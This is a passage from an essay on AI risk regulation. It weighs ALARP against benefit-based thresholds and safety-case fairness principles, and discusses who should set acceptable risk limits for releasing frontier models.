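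Developers would still have an incentive to underestimate risk. A developer whose model was worth £5 billion a year could satisfy ALARP by lowering its risk estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, and no outsider could easily prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive and, because risk estimates are so unreliable, recommend that for now a numerical limit should inform the decision to release a model but not determine it. Developers would use the limit mainly to work out which abilities call for which safeguards, and then test for those abilities, which are easier to measure than risk. This is sensible for a company, but a regulator also needs to know what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

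*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, proposes a stricter rule. It was written for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that presents authors' own views, not the institute's. Under the proposal, developers would estimate the total risk of what they are doing and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. On the original figures, this rule would let the developer release the £100 million model, whereas ALARP would not.

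But their total includes unforeseen dangers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the testers missed a way to misuse the model, and that this misuse would carry a 1 in 100 yearly chance of the same disaster. That adds another 1 in 10,000 to the overall risk, doubling it. Collman and colleagues expect an honest total for frontier development to be far higher than companies admit, and think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding.

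They also answer the complaint that any such number would be a guess. Engineers in mature industries put numbers on their uncertainty and revise them as they learn. A published guess is easier to criticise than an unstated one, but it should not be enough to earn permission, because critics can show that a guess is badly supported even if they can't supply a better one.

### People who never agreed to the risk

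If the model's benefits are worth £5 billion a year, with the original figures and safeguard A, the developer may release it under both tests unless there is also an absolute limit. The £5 billion might consist of £100 a year for each of 50 million users, while the disaster might kill 100,000 people in a city where hardly anyone uses the model. Both tests add up everybody's gains and losses, so enough small gains can outweigh a catastrophe for other people.

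A defender of the calculation can reply that people impose risks on each other all the time, for example by driving, and that nobody could do much if every stranger had a veto. If the benefits and the danger were spread evenly over Britain, each person would gain about £70 a year in return for a 1 in 7 million chance of death, which most people would probably accept. Valuing a life at £2 million puts the cost of that risk at about 30p.

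This reply works only if the people in danger share the benefits. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) would require developers to argue that the benefits are shared. Its proposed safety case starts from four principles of medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Developers would have to show that benefits and tolerable remaining risks are fairly distributed among everyone affected, and that no group bears only risk. A model sold only in Britain would not meet this requirement if its most likely victims lived abroad and gained nothing from it.

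However, a fair distribution of risk does not make the total risk acceptable. A model that spread its risks and benefits equally across everyone could pass this part of the argument, no matter how high the risk. Habli and colleagues require the remaining risk to be tolerable but set no numerical limit, so their argument would have to be combined with one.

Another reply is to make the developer pay for the harm. At £2 million a life, the disaster would cost £200 billion. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, insurance against it would cost £20 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. The developer would then have a reason to care about people outside its market. But few insurers could pay £200 billion, and the money could not compensate the people who died.

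The hardest objection to an absolute limit is that withholding a model also harms people who never agreed to it. If the £5 billion benefit came entirely from saving lives, for instance through better medical research, it would represent 2,500 lives a year at £2 million each. An absolute limit would give up those lives to prevent ten expected deaths. Supporters of a limit can say that £2 million per death leaves out much of the damage, because a disaster that killed 100,000 people at once could also destroy a city or bring down a government. They can also ask for proof that the model would save the 2,500. But if the developer could prove it, a limit a thousand times lower than the model's actual risk would be very hard to defend to the patients.

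Somebody has to make that choice for people who cannot all be asked. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* uses Starr's work to argue that engineers cannot determine acceptable risk without considering public values. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, and better incentives, because the companies do not bear most of the harm. But a national regulator answers only to its own public, so people in other countries could still face the risk without having a say.
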